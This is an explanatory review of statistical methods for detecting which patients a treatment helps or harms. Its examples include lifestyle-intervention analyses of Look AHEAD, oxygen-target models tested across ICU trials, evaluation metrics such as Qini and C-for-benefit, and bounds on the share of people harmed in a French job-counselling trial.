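Coonan, Schnell and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Bayesian credible subgroups method to identify populations benefiting from treatment*, objected that an average benefit in a large group does not show that every kind of patient in it benefits. They fitted a regression model with four characteristics (age, sex, HbA1c and self-rated health) to 4,893 patients, starting from the assumption that the effect probably does not vary much. They then calculated a range of plausible effects for every combination of the four characteristics at once. Combinations for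 which the whole range shows a benefit form a set D, and combinations for which at least part of the range does form a larger set S. If B is the true set of combinations that benefit, then

P(D ⊆ B ⊆ S | data) ≥ 0.80

Fewer than 0.5 percent of the patients were in D and fewer than 2 percent were outside S. For the remaining 97 percent or more, the data could not show whether the programme helped. Even when Coonan and colleagues lowered the required probability to 50 percent, D included fewer than 10 percent of the patients.

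Researchers in Utrecht found much larger differences. *Heterogeneity of treatment effects from an intensive lifestyle weight loss intervention* (2019) used a penalized Cox model, a regression for the time until an event that shrinks unreliable coefficients toward zero, and let every characteristic change the programme's effect. The researchers then sorted the patients into quarters by predicted effect. From the best predicted effect to the worst, the quarters' hazard ratios were 0.64 (0.49 to 0.83), 0.81, 1.13 and 1.37 (1.09 to 1.73). One of the researchers, Jan Westerink, advised caution about very intensive programmes for some kinds of patients, according to the medical conference organizer CMHC. But the model was fitted to the outcomes of these same 4,901 patients. Sorting them by its predictions would therefore produce some apparent benefit at one end and harm at the other even if the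 programme affected everyone equally. Shrinking the coefficients reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Two later studies also tested their subgroups on the same patients used to find them. In 2025, Komura, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues' *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses* estimated effects with a Bayesian version of the causal forest, then fitted a simple decision tree to the estimates so that doctors could read the result. The preprint *Subgroup-Specific Cardiovascular Effects of Intensive Lifestyle Intervention* (2025) used a causal forest like the one Baum and colleagues used, but its forest split patients by mental health, duration of diabetes, and urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio, a sign of kidney damage.

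In a 2024 conference presentation, *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of an Intensive Lifestyle Intervention*, Davis, Huckfeldt and colleagues also used causal forests and found no variation in the effect on cardiovascular illness or death. They did find clear variation in how much patients' weight and HbA1c fell in the first year, but it had disappeared by the fourth. Patients who responded well in the first year were no more likely than others to respond well in the fourth.

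| Analysis | Most likely to benefit | Least likely to benefit, or harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | Everyone outside the harmed group | HbA1c below 6.8% and poor self-rated health |
| Coonan and colleagues | Middle-aged women with poor self-rated health and HbA1c of 6.5% or more | Middle-aged and older men with excellent self-rated health and HbA1c below 6.5% |
| Bancks and colleagues | HbA1c of 6.8% or less | HbA1c of 8.2% or more |
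| Komura and colleagues | No cardiovascular disease and HbA1c below 7% | A past heart attack |
| *Subgroup-Specific Cardiovascular Effects* | Good mental health and a raised albumin ratio | Poorer mental health or a low albumin ratio |
| Davis and colleagues | No difference found | No difference found |

### Self-rated health and blood sugar

The sharpest conflict concerns self-rated health. Baum and colleagues found harm among patients who rated their health as poor, while Coonan and colleagues describe such patients as the ones who benefit. But the coefficients that Coonan and colleagues publish point the other way. Their model predicts the log odds of having an event, and these rise with age and are higher for men, as one would expect. For a woman whose self-rated health is one unit below the model's reference point and whose HbA1c is one unit above it, the programme changes the log odds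 by

−0.22 + 0.19 + 0.32 = +0.29

This multiplies her odds of an event by about 1.34, so the programme would harm the kind of patient the paper describes as benefiting. The most likely explanation is that the paper swaps the labels for benefit and harm. If so, its model matches the finding by Baum and colleagues that patients with poor self-rated health do worse in the programme.

The 2025 preprint gives that idea some indirect support. It found a benefit only in patients who had both good mental health and a raised albumin ratio. The abstract gives a hazard ratio of 0.87 with an interval of 0.48 to 0.87, which cannot be right because an estimate should not equal one of the limits of its own interval; about 0.65 would fit. But general and mental health are different scores, and a lack of benefit is not harm. All of these analyses also use the same patients, so their agreement is much weaker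 evidence than agreement between separate trials would be.

The studies disagree about blood sugar too. Bancks and colleagues, who had data on all 5,145 patients, divided them into fifths by HbA1c. The hazard ratio was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88) in the lowest fifth and 1.27 (1.02 to 1.58) in the highest. Baum and colleagues had placed everyone in that highest fifth among the patients who benefited. Both results could be true, because the benefit Baum and colleagues found was an average over a much larger group, but a doctor would warn different patients depending on which study they followed.

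Bancks and colleagues report strong statistical evidence for this pattern (P < 0.0001), but it deserves some scepticism. They chose to examine HbA1c because their earlier analysis of the same trial had found harm in a cluster of patients with high HbA1c, so they tested the idea on the same data that suggested it. Their intervals also look too narrow for the number of events in each fifth. The 204 events in the highest fifth would alone give an interval of about 0.97 to 1.67. The published figures probably rely on a trend fitted across all patients.

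The apparent harm to patients with high HbA1c also depends on the choice of outcome. In the highest fifth, patients in the programme had more strokes, heart attacks and admissions for angina than controls, but fewer of them died, from cardiovascular disease or from any cause. Bancks and colleagues suggest that doctors may have watched these patients more closely and detected milder events. If so, better care would look like harm in the combined outcome, which counts an admission for angina the same as a death.

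Komura and colleagues agree that patients with lower HbA1c benefit, at least those with no history of cardiovascular disease. In that group, the programme reduced the risk of an event within seven years by 3.2 percentage points (0.8 to 5.7). Among the 281 patients who had already had a heart attack, it raised the risk by an estimated 9.8 points, but the interval runs from a 1.5-point reduction to a 21-point increase. These findings are hard to reconcile with the 2025 preprint, in which the patients who benefited had more existing illness and more risk factors.

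### Why the harmed group keeps changing

About 800 of the 4,901 patients had a main-outcome event, which is a lot for a trial but few for a search of this kind. Suppose the programme lowered every patient's risk by half a percentage point. In a group containing a quarter of the patients, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, so roughly one such group in 60 would show an increase in risk of 4 points or more. Splitting each of 84 characteristics in two and combining them in pairs gives almost 14,000 groups. If each contained about a quarter of the patients, more than 200 would probably show an increase that large by chance.

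Many patient characteristics are also correlated. Patients in the lowest fifth for HbA1c had typically had diabetes for two or three years, compared with seven years for those in the highest fifth. If one of these characteristics changes the treatment's effect, a tree may split on the other because, by chance, it fits a particular sample slightly better. A small change in the data can then change which characteristic defines the harmed group, even if many of the same people are in it. Gong and colleagues tested one simple rule of this kind, which separated patients who had had diabetes for six years or less and took no insulin from all other patients. The cardiovascular effect did not differ significantly between the two groups.

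The researchers also made different choices. Coonan and colleagues considered 4 characteristics, Komura and colleagues 47, and Baum and colleagues 84. Komura and colleagues counted only events in the first seven years and excluded 304 patients who had left the trial before then without an event. They also measured effects as differences in risk, while the Utrecht team used hazard ratios. A treatment that cuts everyone's risk by a fifth prevents four events per 100 patients whose risk is 20 percent but only one per 100 whose risk is 5 percent. Its effect therefore varies between patients when measured as a difference in risk but not when measured as a ratio, so researchers can find different groups depending on which scale they use.

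The trial was too small to reliably detect moderate harm to a small group, so the null result from Davis and colleagues is weak evidence that no such group exists. But the evidence that any particular group was harmed is not strong enough to justify excluding those patients from a weight-loss programme.

### Matching patients to avoid false subgroups

*Preventing false discovery of heterogeneous treatment effect subgroups in randomized trials* (Rigdon, Baiocchi and Basu, 2018) proposes a way to make such searches more reliable. Sanjay Basu had also worked on the 2017 reanalysis of Look AHEAD. The paper addresses the risk that randomization, which balances the two arms of a whole trial, may leave them unbalanced within a subgroup. In a blood pressure trial, for example, a drug may seem to work especially well in Black patients with high readings. If the patients in that subgroup who got the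 drug happened to have healthier kidneys than those who did not, kidney health rather than the drug may explain the difference.

Their method, mCART, first matches each treated patient with a control who is as similar as possible on 10 to 15 important characteristics, and discards any pair that differs in a category such as sex or race. Each pair gets a score of −1 if only the control had an event, +1 if only the treated patient did, and 0 if their outcomes were the same. mCART then fits a single decision tree that predicts the score from patients' characteristics and splits only where the difference is statistically significant. The researchers then use the full trial to estimate the effect in each group. Because the tree is fitted to matched pairs, the treated and control patients in any group it finds should be similar.

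Rigdon and colleagues tested mCART on simulated trials with known true effects and compared it with logistic regression, an ordinary random forest and a causal forest (which they call a gradient forest).

| Simulated trial | Real groups | mCART | Logistic regression | Random forest | Causal forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cancer patients | None | 0 found | 2 found | 5 found | 5 found |
| 6,000 heart patients | None | 0 found | 448 found | 2 found | 24 found |
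| 200 cancer patients | 2 | 0 found | 4 found, at least half false | 6 found, at least half false | 10 found, at least half false |
| 6,000 heart patients | 4 | All 4 found | Only false groups | Only false groups | Only false groups |

In another simulated heart trial, the average effect was zero because benefit and harm cancelled out, as Baum and colleagues believed had happened in Look AHEAD. Again, mCART found all four real groups and the other methods found only false ones.

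The comparison is weaker evidence against causal forests than it appears. Rigdon and colleagues simulated only one trial for each situation, so chance may have affected the results. They also turned the forest's estimates into groups by fitting another tree to them. Those estimates are smooth averages that depend only on patients' characteristics, so a tree can find "significant" differences among them even when the variation is pure noise. A researcher who first tested whether the forest had found any real variation, or who checked the groups on separate patients as Baum and colleagues did, would probably report fewer false groups. mCART's caution can also make it miss real differences. In the small cancer trial, it failed to detect that the treatment helped younger women a lot but, on average, did nothing for older women.

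## Oxygen targets in intensive care: testing predicted harm on new patients

Baum and colleagues tested their harmed group on patients they had kept out of the search, but those patients came from the same trial. A harder test is to build a model on one trial and see whether it can predict whom the treatment helps or harms in another trial, with different hospitals and doctors. Researchers have done this for the decision of how much oxygen to give intensive care patients on ventilators.

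Too little oxygen damages organs, but too much may also do harm. Doctors adjust the oxygen they give according to oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, which they read from a clip on the patient's finger. Trials comparing lower and higher saturation targets have repeatedly found no difference in average mortality. In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults* (2024), Buell, Spicer and colleagues asked whether some patients nonetheless do better with less oxygen and others do worse.

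### A model trained on one trial and tested on another

The training data came from PILOT, a trial at one US medical centre. Buell and colleagues used 1,682 of its patients, 808 with a saturation target of 90 percent and 874 with a target of 98 percent, and left out those with an intermediate target. The test data came from ICU-ROX, a trial of 965 patients in 21 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. In that trial, 484 patients got as little oxygen as would keep their saturation above 90 percent, and 481 got usual care, which allowed anything from 91 to 100 percent. Neither trial found a clear average difference in outcomes between its groups. In ICU-ROX, 35.7 percent of patients on less oxygen and 34.5 percent on usual oxygen had died by day 180, according to *Conservative oxygen therapy during mechanical ventilation*.

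The model used only facts recorded before treatment began, such as age, sex, diagnosis, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and estimated risk of death. Buell and colleagues compared six algorithms within PILOT and chose one that builds decision trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Like a causal forest, this algorithm first subtracts the predictable part of each patient's outcome. Buell and colleagues then applied the finished model to the ICU-ROX patients.

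For individual patients, the predicted effect of the lower target ranged from a reduction of 27.2 percentage points in 28-day mortality to an increase of 34.4 points. Blood pressure, heart rate, age and carbon dioxide in the blood influenced the predictions most. Patients expected to do better with less oxygen were older and more often had a brain injury. Those expected to do better with more oxygen were younger, had faster heart rates and more often had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

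### Deaths among patients with similar predictions

Nobody can check such a prediction for a single patient. But ICU-ROX had assigned oxygen targets at random, so Buell and colleagues could divide its patients into thirds by predicted effect and compare the two arms within each third.

| Patients predicted to do better with | Deaths by day 28, lower target | Deaths by day 28, higher target | Difference in points (95% interval) |
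|---|---|---|---|
| Less oxygen | 54 of 165 (32.7%) | 61 of 157 (38.9%) | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Either target | 47 of 164 (28.7%) | 45 of 158 (28.5%) | +0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| More oxygen | 51 of 155 (32.9%) | 33 of 166 (19.9%) | +13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

The effects fall in the predicted order, and an interaction test gave a P value of 0.02. This is more convincing than a similar P value from the Look AHEAD searches, because the researchers had fixed the model before applying it to these patients and needed only one main test.

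The evidence for harm is much stronger than the evidence for benefit. Among patients predicted to need more oxygen, the whole interval lies above zero, but among those predicted to need less, it runs from a large benefit to a moderate harm. The comparison also cannot confirm the most extreme predictions, because each third averages over more than 300 people. A patient with a predicted increase of 34 points may face an increase of only 10.

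### How many deaths the model would have prevented

Buell and colleagues estimate that mortality would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (1.9 to 10.9) if all ICU-ROX patients had received the target the model predicted would be better for them, instead of a randomly assigned one. *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, a review that argues for individualized oxygen therapy, repeats the figure. The death counts suggest a smaller reduction. The table below applies the observed death rates to several policies. In the last two rows, the middle third of patients get the higher target, since the choice of target made almost no difference to them.

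| Policy | Mortality at 28 days |
|---|---|
| Lower target for everyone | 31.4% |
| Random assignment, as in the trial | 30.2% |
| Higher target for everyone | 29.1% |
| The model's choice | 27.0% |
| The opposite of the model's choice | 33.4% |

The published 6.4 points match the gap between following the model and doing the opposite. But about half of the patients had by chance received the target the model would have chosen, so following the model would have saved about 3.1 points compared with what happened.

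In a hospital that already uses the higher target, using the model would lower mortality by 2.0 percentage points, entirely by moving the first third of patients to less oxygen. Dividing that third's interval by three gives a range from a 1.4-point increase in mortality to a 5.5-point decrease. ICU-ROX therefore provides fairly good evidence that the effect varies, but it does not establish that using the model is better than giving everyone the higher target.

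### Measuring whether a model ranks and sizes effects correctly

The Qini curve is a less crude way to judge a ranking than comparing thirds. It shows how the overall result changes as doctors extend a treatment to more people, starting with those the model expects to benefit most. In ICU-ROX, giving the lower target to the first third reduces overall mortality by 2.0 percentage points compared with giving it to nobody. Adding the middle third changes almost nothing, and adding the last third turns the reduction into a 2.3-point increase. If doctors picked patients at random, mortality would rise steadily, by 0.8 points after one third, 1.6 after two and 2.3 after all three. Mortality is therefore 2.8 points lower with the model's ranking than with random selection after one third, and 3.6 points lower after two. A Qini value summarizes the area between the two curves, and a value above zero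 means the ranking is better than random. Buell and colleagues report an adjusted value of 2.27.

Rank-weighted average effects measure the same gap per person treated. In the first third of the ranking, the lower target reduced mortality by 6.1 points, while across the whole trial it raised mortality by 2.3, a difference of 8.5 after rounding. For the first two thirds together, the difference is 5.3. Plotting this difference for every possible cut-off gives the targeting operator characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUTOC. The AUTOC gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, so it is useful for finding a small group that a treatment hurts badly when patients are ranked by predicted harm instead of benefit.

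C-for-benefit, a third measure, compares pairs of patients, one from each arm, who have about the same predicted effect. A pair's observed effect is +1 if only the patient on the lower target died, −1 if only the patient on the higher target died, and 0 if both died or both survived. Here is an invented example.

| Pair | Predicted effect on mortality | Patient on lower target | Patient on higher target | Observed effect |
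|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 points | Survived | Died | −1 |
| B | −4 points | Survived | Survived | 0 |
| C | +3 points | Survived | Died | −1 |
| D | +15 points | Died | Survived | +1 |

There are six ways to compare two of these pairs. A and C have the same observed effect, so that comparison does not count. In four of the other five, all except B and C, the pair with the higher prediction also has the higher observed effect. The C-for-benefit is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. Guessing would give about 0.5.

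The oxygen model scored 0.55 (0.50 to 0.60). Even a useful model would fall well short of a perfect score, because much about whether a patient dies is unpredictable. If the true death rates in the three thirds were exactly those observed, sorting patients into those thirds would still score only about 0.56. The result is compatible with a useful model, but the interval also includes 0.50, the score expected from a useless one.

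All three measures judge the order of the predictions and say little about their size. If a model predicts −10 points for half of the patients and +10 for the other half, and a trial shows −5 and +5, the ranking is right but the effects are twice too large. A calibration test detects this by fitting

Y − m̂ = α · τ̄ · (W − p̂) + β · (τ̂(x) − τ̄) · (W − p̂) + error

where τ̂(x) is the predicted effect, τ̄ is its average, and W − p̂ and Y − m̂ are the residuals that a causal forest uses. If the average prediction is right, α is 1. If the predicted variation is right, β is 1. In the example β is 0.5, and if the variation were pure noise it would be 0.

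Buell and colleagues used a simpler check, comparing the average prediction in each third with the observed effect, and judged the model well calibrated. But the observed effects have intervals about 20 points wide, so this check could miss quite large errors. The model also performed less well when they swapped the trials, training it on ICU-ROX and testing it on PILOT. They attribute this to the smaller training sample, which is plausible, but the evidence for the model would be stronger if it had performed well in both directions.

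### UK-ROX and the limits of a neutral average

*Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports on UK-ROX, a later and much larger trial that randomly assigned 16,500 ventilated patients in 97 UK intensive care units to a 90 percent oxygen saturation target or usual care. By day 90, 35.4 percent of patients in the target group and 34.9 percent of those in the usual care group had died. The adjusted difference was 0.7 percentage points (−0.7 to 2.0). *Conservative versus liberal oxygen therapy for mechanically ventilated patients*, a later analysis that pooled UK-ROX with other trials, also found no difference on average.

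As with Look AHEAD, a neutral average could still hide a mixture of benefit and harm, and a larger trial only measures that average more precisely. UK-ROX tested whether the effect differed by diagnosis, COVID-19 status, ethnic group and, in an unplanned analysis, severity of illness. No interaction test was significant. This is fairly informative for sepsis, because 5,443 patients had it, enough to estimate the effect to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The margin is about 5 points for the 1,504 patients with hypoxic brain injury, which is caused by a lack of oxygen. It is about 10 points for the 363 patients with another acute brain injury, so the trial could easily have missed a serious harm or benefit in that group.

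These tests also provide only limited evidence about the model, because diagnosis explains only part of its predictions. Of the 96 ICU-ROX patients with sepsis, the model placed 43 in the third predicted to need more oxygen, 33 in the middle third and 20 in the third predicted to need less. It relied more on blood pressure, heart rate and age, but Martin and colleagues did not test subgroups based on any of these.

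The two arms of UK-ROX also received fairly similar treatment, which is another reason for caution. Typical saturation was 93.3 percent in the target arm and 95.1 percent in usual care, whereas PILOT's targets were eight points apart. If some patients need a saturation of 98 percent, few of them would have got it in either arm of UK-ROX.

### Cardiac arrest and the predictions for brain injury

LOGICAL, another trial, tested oxygen targets in patients who were unconscious after cardiac arrest, a group that the model often predicted would benefit from less oxygen. Doctors had suspected that excess oxygen after an arrest adds to the brain damage caused by the earlier lack of it. The investigators randomly assigned 882 patients to less oxygen and 958 to more, according to the American College of Cardiology's *LOGICAL* (2026). After 180 days, 38.2 percent of patients on less oxygen had survived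 with a good functional outcome, compared with 39.7 percent on more. *Oxygen targets don't change outcomes after cardiac arrest* (Chapman, 2026) gives a risk ratio of 0.97 (0.87 to 1.09) and reports similar results whatever the cause of the arrest or the first heart rhythm. Overall survival was 48.0 percent with less oxygen and 49.7 percent with more. Allowing for chance, these figures are consistent with less oxygen raising survival by at most about 3 percentage points.

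ICU-ROX had suggested a far larger effect. In its subgroup with suspected hypoxic brain injury, 43 percent of patients given less oxygen had died by day 180, compared with 59 percent of those given usual oxygen, according to Critical Care Reviews. Given the results of LOGICAL, most of this 16-point difference was probably due to chance.

That matters for the oxygen model because Buell and colleagues tested it on the same ICU-ROX patients. Of the 166 with hypoxic brain injury, 84 were in the third predicted to do better with less oxygen. If those 84 had a 16-point reduction in mortality, they would account for about 4 of the 6.1 points of benefit in that third. The model was trained on PILOT, so their outcomes in ICU-ROX did not influence its predictions. But a favorable chance result among them could still have made its predictions of benefit look more accurate than they were.

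LOGICAL does not refute the model outright. The model had placed 36 of the 166 patients in the third predicted to need more oxygen, so it did not predict that less is better for everyone with hypoxic brain injury. LOGICAL also does not cover brain injuries from other causes, such as a blow to the head. Buell and colleagues concede that their predictions for those patients conflict with an earlier subgroup analysis. LOGICAL has little bearing on the predictions of harm from less oxygen, because hypoxic brain injury was uncommon in the third where that harm appeared in ICU-ROX.

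In MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest*, Paul Young, who co-led LOGICAL and worked on the model, concludes that doctors need not avoid mildly raised oxygen levels after a cardiac arrest. He still considers it reasonable to avoid levels that are too low or extremely high.

### The trials that could settle the question

Nobody appears to have published a test of the model on data from UK-ROX or from Mega-ROX, an even larger trial that Young leads. Mega-ROX has enrolled 40,000 patients in 137 intensive care units across 14 countries, according to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand (MRINZ). The trial's registration, ANZCTR's *The Mega Randomised Registry Trial Comparing Conservative vs. Liberal OXygenation Targets*, states that less oxygen may be best for some diagnoses and more for others. The investigators therefore planned separate trials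 within the main one for about 6,900 patients with hypoxic brain injury, 9,000 with other acute brain injuries and 10,400 with sepsis. Each would have more than a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference in mortality of 3 to 4 percentage points.

Young and other researchers, including several of his co-authors on the 2024 paper, now plan to test the model. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Machine learning to personalise oxygen therapy in the intensive care unit* (2026) describes a five-year programme with a budget of about NZ$5 million. The researchers will first refine the model with data from the world's largest oxygen trial, then evaluate it in a new trial with more than 24,000 patients.

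A trial of that size would be reasonable. With two equal arms and 30 percent mortality, it would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a reduction in mortality of about 1.9 percentage points. That is close to the 2.0-point reduction that the ICU-ROX data suggest, compared with giving everyone the higher target. The trial would also test whether the model's advice helps in practice, which the existing data cannot show because doctors may not follow the advice and patients may not reach the recommended target.

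### How many patients a search needs

Suppose a trial has n people, half of them treated, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√n. If the people are split into two equal groups, the standard error of each group's effect is 2σ/√(n/2), and the standard error of the difference between the two effects is 4σ/√n, twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference between groups therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the difference is half as large. This assumes that researchers already know which groups to compare, and they need more people if they must also find the groups.

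In *Causal Forests in Practice*, Aktary, Lalani and colleagues (2026) analyzed a small trial of 263 adults with low incomes in British Columbia. About half received coupons worth 21 Canadian dollars a week for food at farmers' markets. The coupons had no clear average effect on diet quality, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a causal forest on 70 percent of the participants, using 12 characteristics, and kept the other 30 percent for testing.

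The forest predicted different effects for different people, but none of the checks confirmed these differences. The calibration test gave a β of 0.44 (P = 0.27), and the AUTOC was slightly negative (−1.02, P = 0.77). The estimated benefit was 2.25 points smaller in the half of the test group with the higher predicted effects than in the other half (interval from 13.5 points smaller to 9 points larger).

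Aktary and colleagues then simulated trials in which the effect of the coupons differed by 5 points between people with more and less education. With 263 participants, the forest detected the difference only 40 percent of the time, and it needed about 1,050 participants to detect it 80 percent of the time. Their trial therefore cannot show that everyone responded alike.

Larger samples do not guarantee success either. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tried 17 methods, including causal forests, on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. No method was consistently reliable, even when the training and test patients came from the same trial. One possible reason is that aspirin's effect varies too little between patients for any method to detect, since it prevented death or dependency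 in only about 13 of every 1,000.

Results can also depend on arbitrary choices in the analysis. In *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, Imai (2026) applied a causal forest to a job-training trial with 722 participants. When he trained the forest on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, the people with the lowest predicted effects appeared to gain about $3,400 a year. When he rotated the split so that everyone was used for both training and testing, they appeared to lose about $3,700. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a review of such models, describes pairs of studies that reached opposite conclusions from the same trial data, and one study whose results changed with the random seed.

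### When individual predictions misstate a group's effect

Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that a hospital or company can misjudge whether it is harming a group if it averages a model's predicted individual effects over the group's members. This can happen even when the model learned from a randomized experiment.

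One reason is that errors that cancel out across the whole population may not cancel out within a group. If a model's predictions are 1 point too low for 900 people and 9 points too high for the other 100, the average error is zero. But if the true effect on those 100 people is −5, the model will predict a benefit of 4. Training makes such errors more likely because it optimizes accuracy across everyone and pulls uncertain predictions toward the overall mean.

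Ratios cause a further problem that even perfect predictions do not solve. Suppose half of a group has a 10 percent risk of death, which a treatment cuts to 5 percent, and the other half has a 40 percent risk, which the treatment leaves unchanged. The individual risk ratios are 0.5 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.75. But the group's overall risk falls only from 25 to 22.5 percent, a ratio of 0.9. The correct average weights each person's ratio by their untreated risk:

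(10 × 0.5 + 40 × 1.0) / (10 + 40) = 0.9

The simple mean can be too high or too low, depending on whether people at high risk have larger or smaller ratios than people at low risk. Persson and colleagues cite Jensen's inequality to argue that it can only be too high, but this example shows that it can be too low.

Their test for such errors needs a randomized experiment that includes the group. It subtracts the effect measured in the experiment from the properly weighted average of the predictions, and flags the group if the difference is more than about two standard errors from zero. They applied it to an experiment at the travel company Booking.com with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. A model had predicted how a free perk would affect hotel bookings. In the five largest countries, the model's errors were no larger than one standard deviation of the measured effects across countries.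 In the smallest countries, they ranged from about two standard deviations too low to more than four too high. Some of that spread must come from noise in the experiment, since small countries have the least reliable measurements.

For the same reason, subtracting the whole estimated error can worsen the predictions for a small group. Persson and colleagues instead subtract a fraction of it, ideally b²/(b² + σ²), where b is the true error and σ is the standard error of its estimate. If b and σ are both 4 points, the best correction subtracts half of the estimated error. Because b is unknown and has to be estimated from the data, they check the corrected predictions against a separate part of the experiment.

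## Job counselling in France: harm that no subgroup analysis can show

The methods described so far are for finding groups that a change harms on average. But a change can also harm people scattered across groups that do no worse on average, and comparing groups will not identify those people. Kallus, of Netflix and Cornell University, worked out what we can still learn from data about such harm and applied his methods to a French trial of job counselling.

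His puzzle about website clicks also applies to job counselling. If half of jobseekers would find work under each of two programmes, switching everyone from one to the other may harm anywhere from none to half of them.

### Bounds on the share of people harmed

Kallus calls the share of people whom a change turns from success to failure the fraction negatively affected, or FNA. If 1 stands for success and 0 for failure, then

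FNA = P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0)

The average effect is the share of people helped minus the share harmed. It stays the same if both shares grow by the same amount, so it does not reveal the fraction negatively affected (FNA).

The success rates do set limits, however. Take 100 people with the same profile, of whom 80 would find work under the old programme and 20 under the new one. At least 60 of them must lose out from the switch. At most 80 can, which happens if the 20 who succeed under the new programme would all have failed under the old one. Averaging such limits over all profiles gives

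E[max(μ(X, 0) − μ(X, 1), 0)] ≤ FNA ≤ E[min(μ(X, 0), 1 − μ(X, 1))]

where μ(X, 0) and μ(X, 1) are the success rates of people with profile X under the old and new options. The upper limit holds because a switch can harm only people who would have succeeded before and who fail afterwards. Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the same data. Recruiting more people makes the estimates of the two limits more precise but does not bring the limits closer together.

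In the next example, the new programme helps one half of the population and hurts the other.

| Group | Success, old programme | Success, new programme | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Half B | 80% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone, if the agency records who is in which half | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Everyone, if it does not | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

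The lower bound is the sum of the average losses of all profiles that lose on average. A complete subgroup analysis would therefore detect all the harm that can be proved from the data. The actual harm could be anywhere between the lower and upper bounds, and subgroup analysis cannot show where.

For each profile, the gap between the bounds equals the smallest of four numbers: the success and failure rates under each option. In the example, it is 20 percentage points in both halves. Researchers can determine the exact share of people harmed only if the gap is zero for practically every profile, meaning that everyone with a given profile has the same outcome under at least one of the two options. For example, if nobody with a given profile finds work under the old programme, the new one cannot stop any of them from finding a job they would otherwise have found. Such certainty is rare, but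 recording characteristics that predict outcomes better can narrow the gap.

### Why the best policy may still harm individuals

The best policy in the example gives half A the new programme and half B the old one. Compared with leaving everyone in the old programme, this raises the overall success rate from 50 to 80 percent, and neither half does worse. But the policy may harm up to 20 percent of half A, or 10 percent of the whole population, who might have found work only under the old programme. Half B may also include people who would have found work only under the new programme, so up to 20 percent of the population may be in the wrong programme.

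Kallus shows that data of this kind can never prove that the best policy puts anyone in the wrong programme. The data can rule this out only in the rare cases where the exact share of people put in the wrong programme is known.

### The average effect on the worst-affected people

The FNA measures the share of people who lose but not how much they lose, which matters when the outcome is an amount such as income. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) measures the size of the losses with conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average effect for the worst-affected fraction α of people. At α = 0.1 it covers the worst-affected tenth, and at α = 1 it equals the average treatment effect.

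Comparing the poorest tenth under each programme does not measure this, because they may be different people. Suppose that incomes under both programmes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the new programme raises the mean by 0.5. Then

CVaR₀.₁ = 0.5 − 1.75 · √(2 − 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between a person's incomes under the two programmes. If ρ is 1, everyone gains 0.5. If ρ is 0.5, the worst-affected tenth lose 1.25 on average. No trial can tell these cases apart.

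Recorded characteristics provide a limit here too. Researchers can estimate the effect for each profile, τ(X), and average it over the tenth of people with the worst profiles. The true worst-affected tenth must do at least as badly:

CVaR_α(individual effects) ≤ CVaR_α(τ(X))

The averages for profiles look milder because they mix people who lose with people who gain. When the outcome is simply success or failure, the CVaR depends only on the average treatment effect (ATE) and the FNA:

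CVaR_α = max{−1, −FNA/α, 1 − (1 − ATE)/α}

In the example with two halves, the worst profile loses 60 percentage points on average. But the switch harms at least 30 percent of the population, so everyone in the worst-affected tenth must go from success to failure.

*Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (Kaji and Cao, 2025) derives similar bounds for outcomes such as earnings. For example, if 30 percent of people earn less than €1,000 a month under an old programme and 40 percent do under a new one, switching to the new one must push at least 10 percent of people below that line. Kaji and Cao also bound the effects on people who would have earned little without a programme. No ordinary subgroup analysis can examine this group, because nobody knows what the programme's participants would have earned without it.

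Kaji and Cao applied their bounds to a welfare reform in Connecticut that replaced modest, indefinite support with more generous support for a limited time. They found that the reform led a substantial share of workers to work more and others to work less. In a trial of microfinance (small loans to poor households), the average effects on most outcomes were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but Kaji and Cao found a clear average gain in livestock among households that would otherwise have owned little.

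### The French reemployment trial

Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand ran the French trial, a large randomized comparison of three kinds of help for unemployed people. One group received the public employment agency's standard services. The second was offered intensive counselling from a public agency, and the third was offered it from private firms. Some people turned the counselling down, so the trial measures the effect of offering it.

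Kallus imagines that France already offers the private counselling and is considering a switch to the public version. He estimates that the switch would raise the share of jobseekers who find work within six months by 1.22 percentage points (90 percent confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8), a relative increase of 4.9 percent. These figures imply that about 25 percent found work with private counselling and 26 percent with public counselling. A government might well make the switch, especially if it saved money.

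If personal characteristics are ignored, the switch could harm anywhere from nobody to about 25 percent of jobseekers, which is everyone who would have found work with private counselling. Kallus then added characteristics recorded before the trial, including age, education, work experience, region and the reason for unemployment. They did not narrow the range much, but they raised the lower bound above zero, and its confidence interval excluded zero. The switch would therefore leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found. He reached the same conclusion about moving from the standard services to either kind of counselling.

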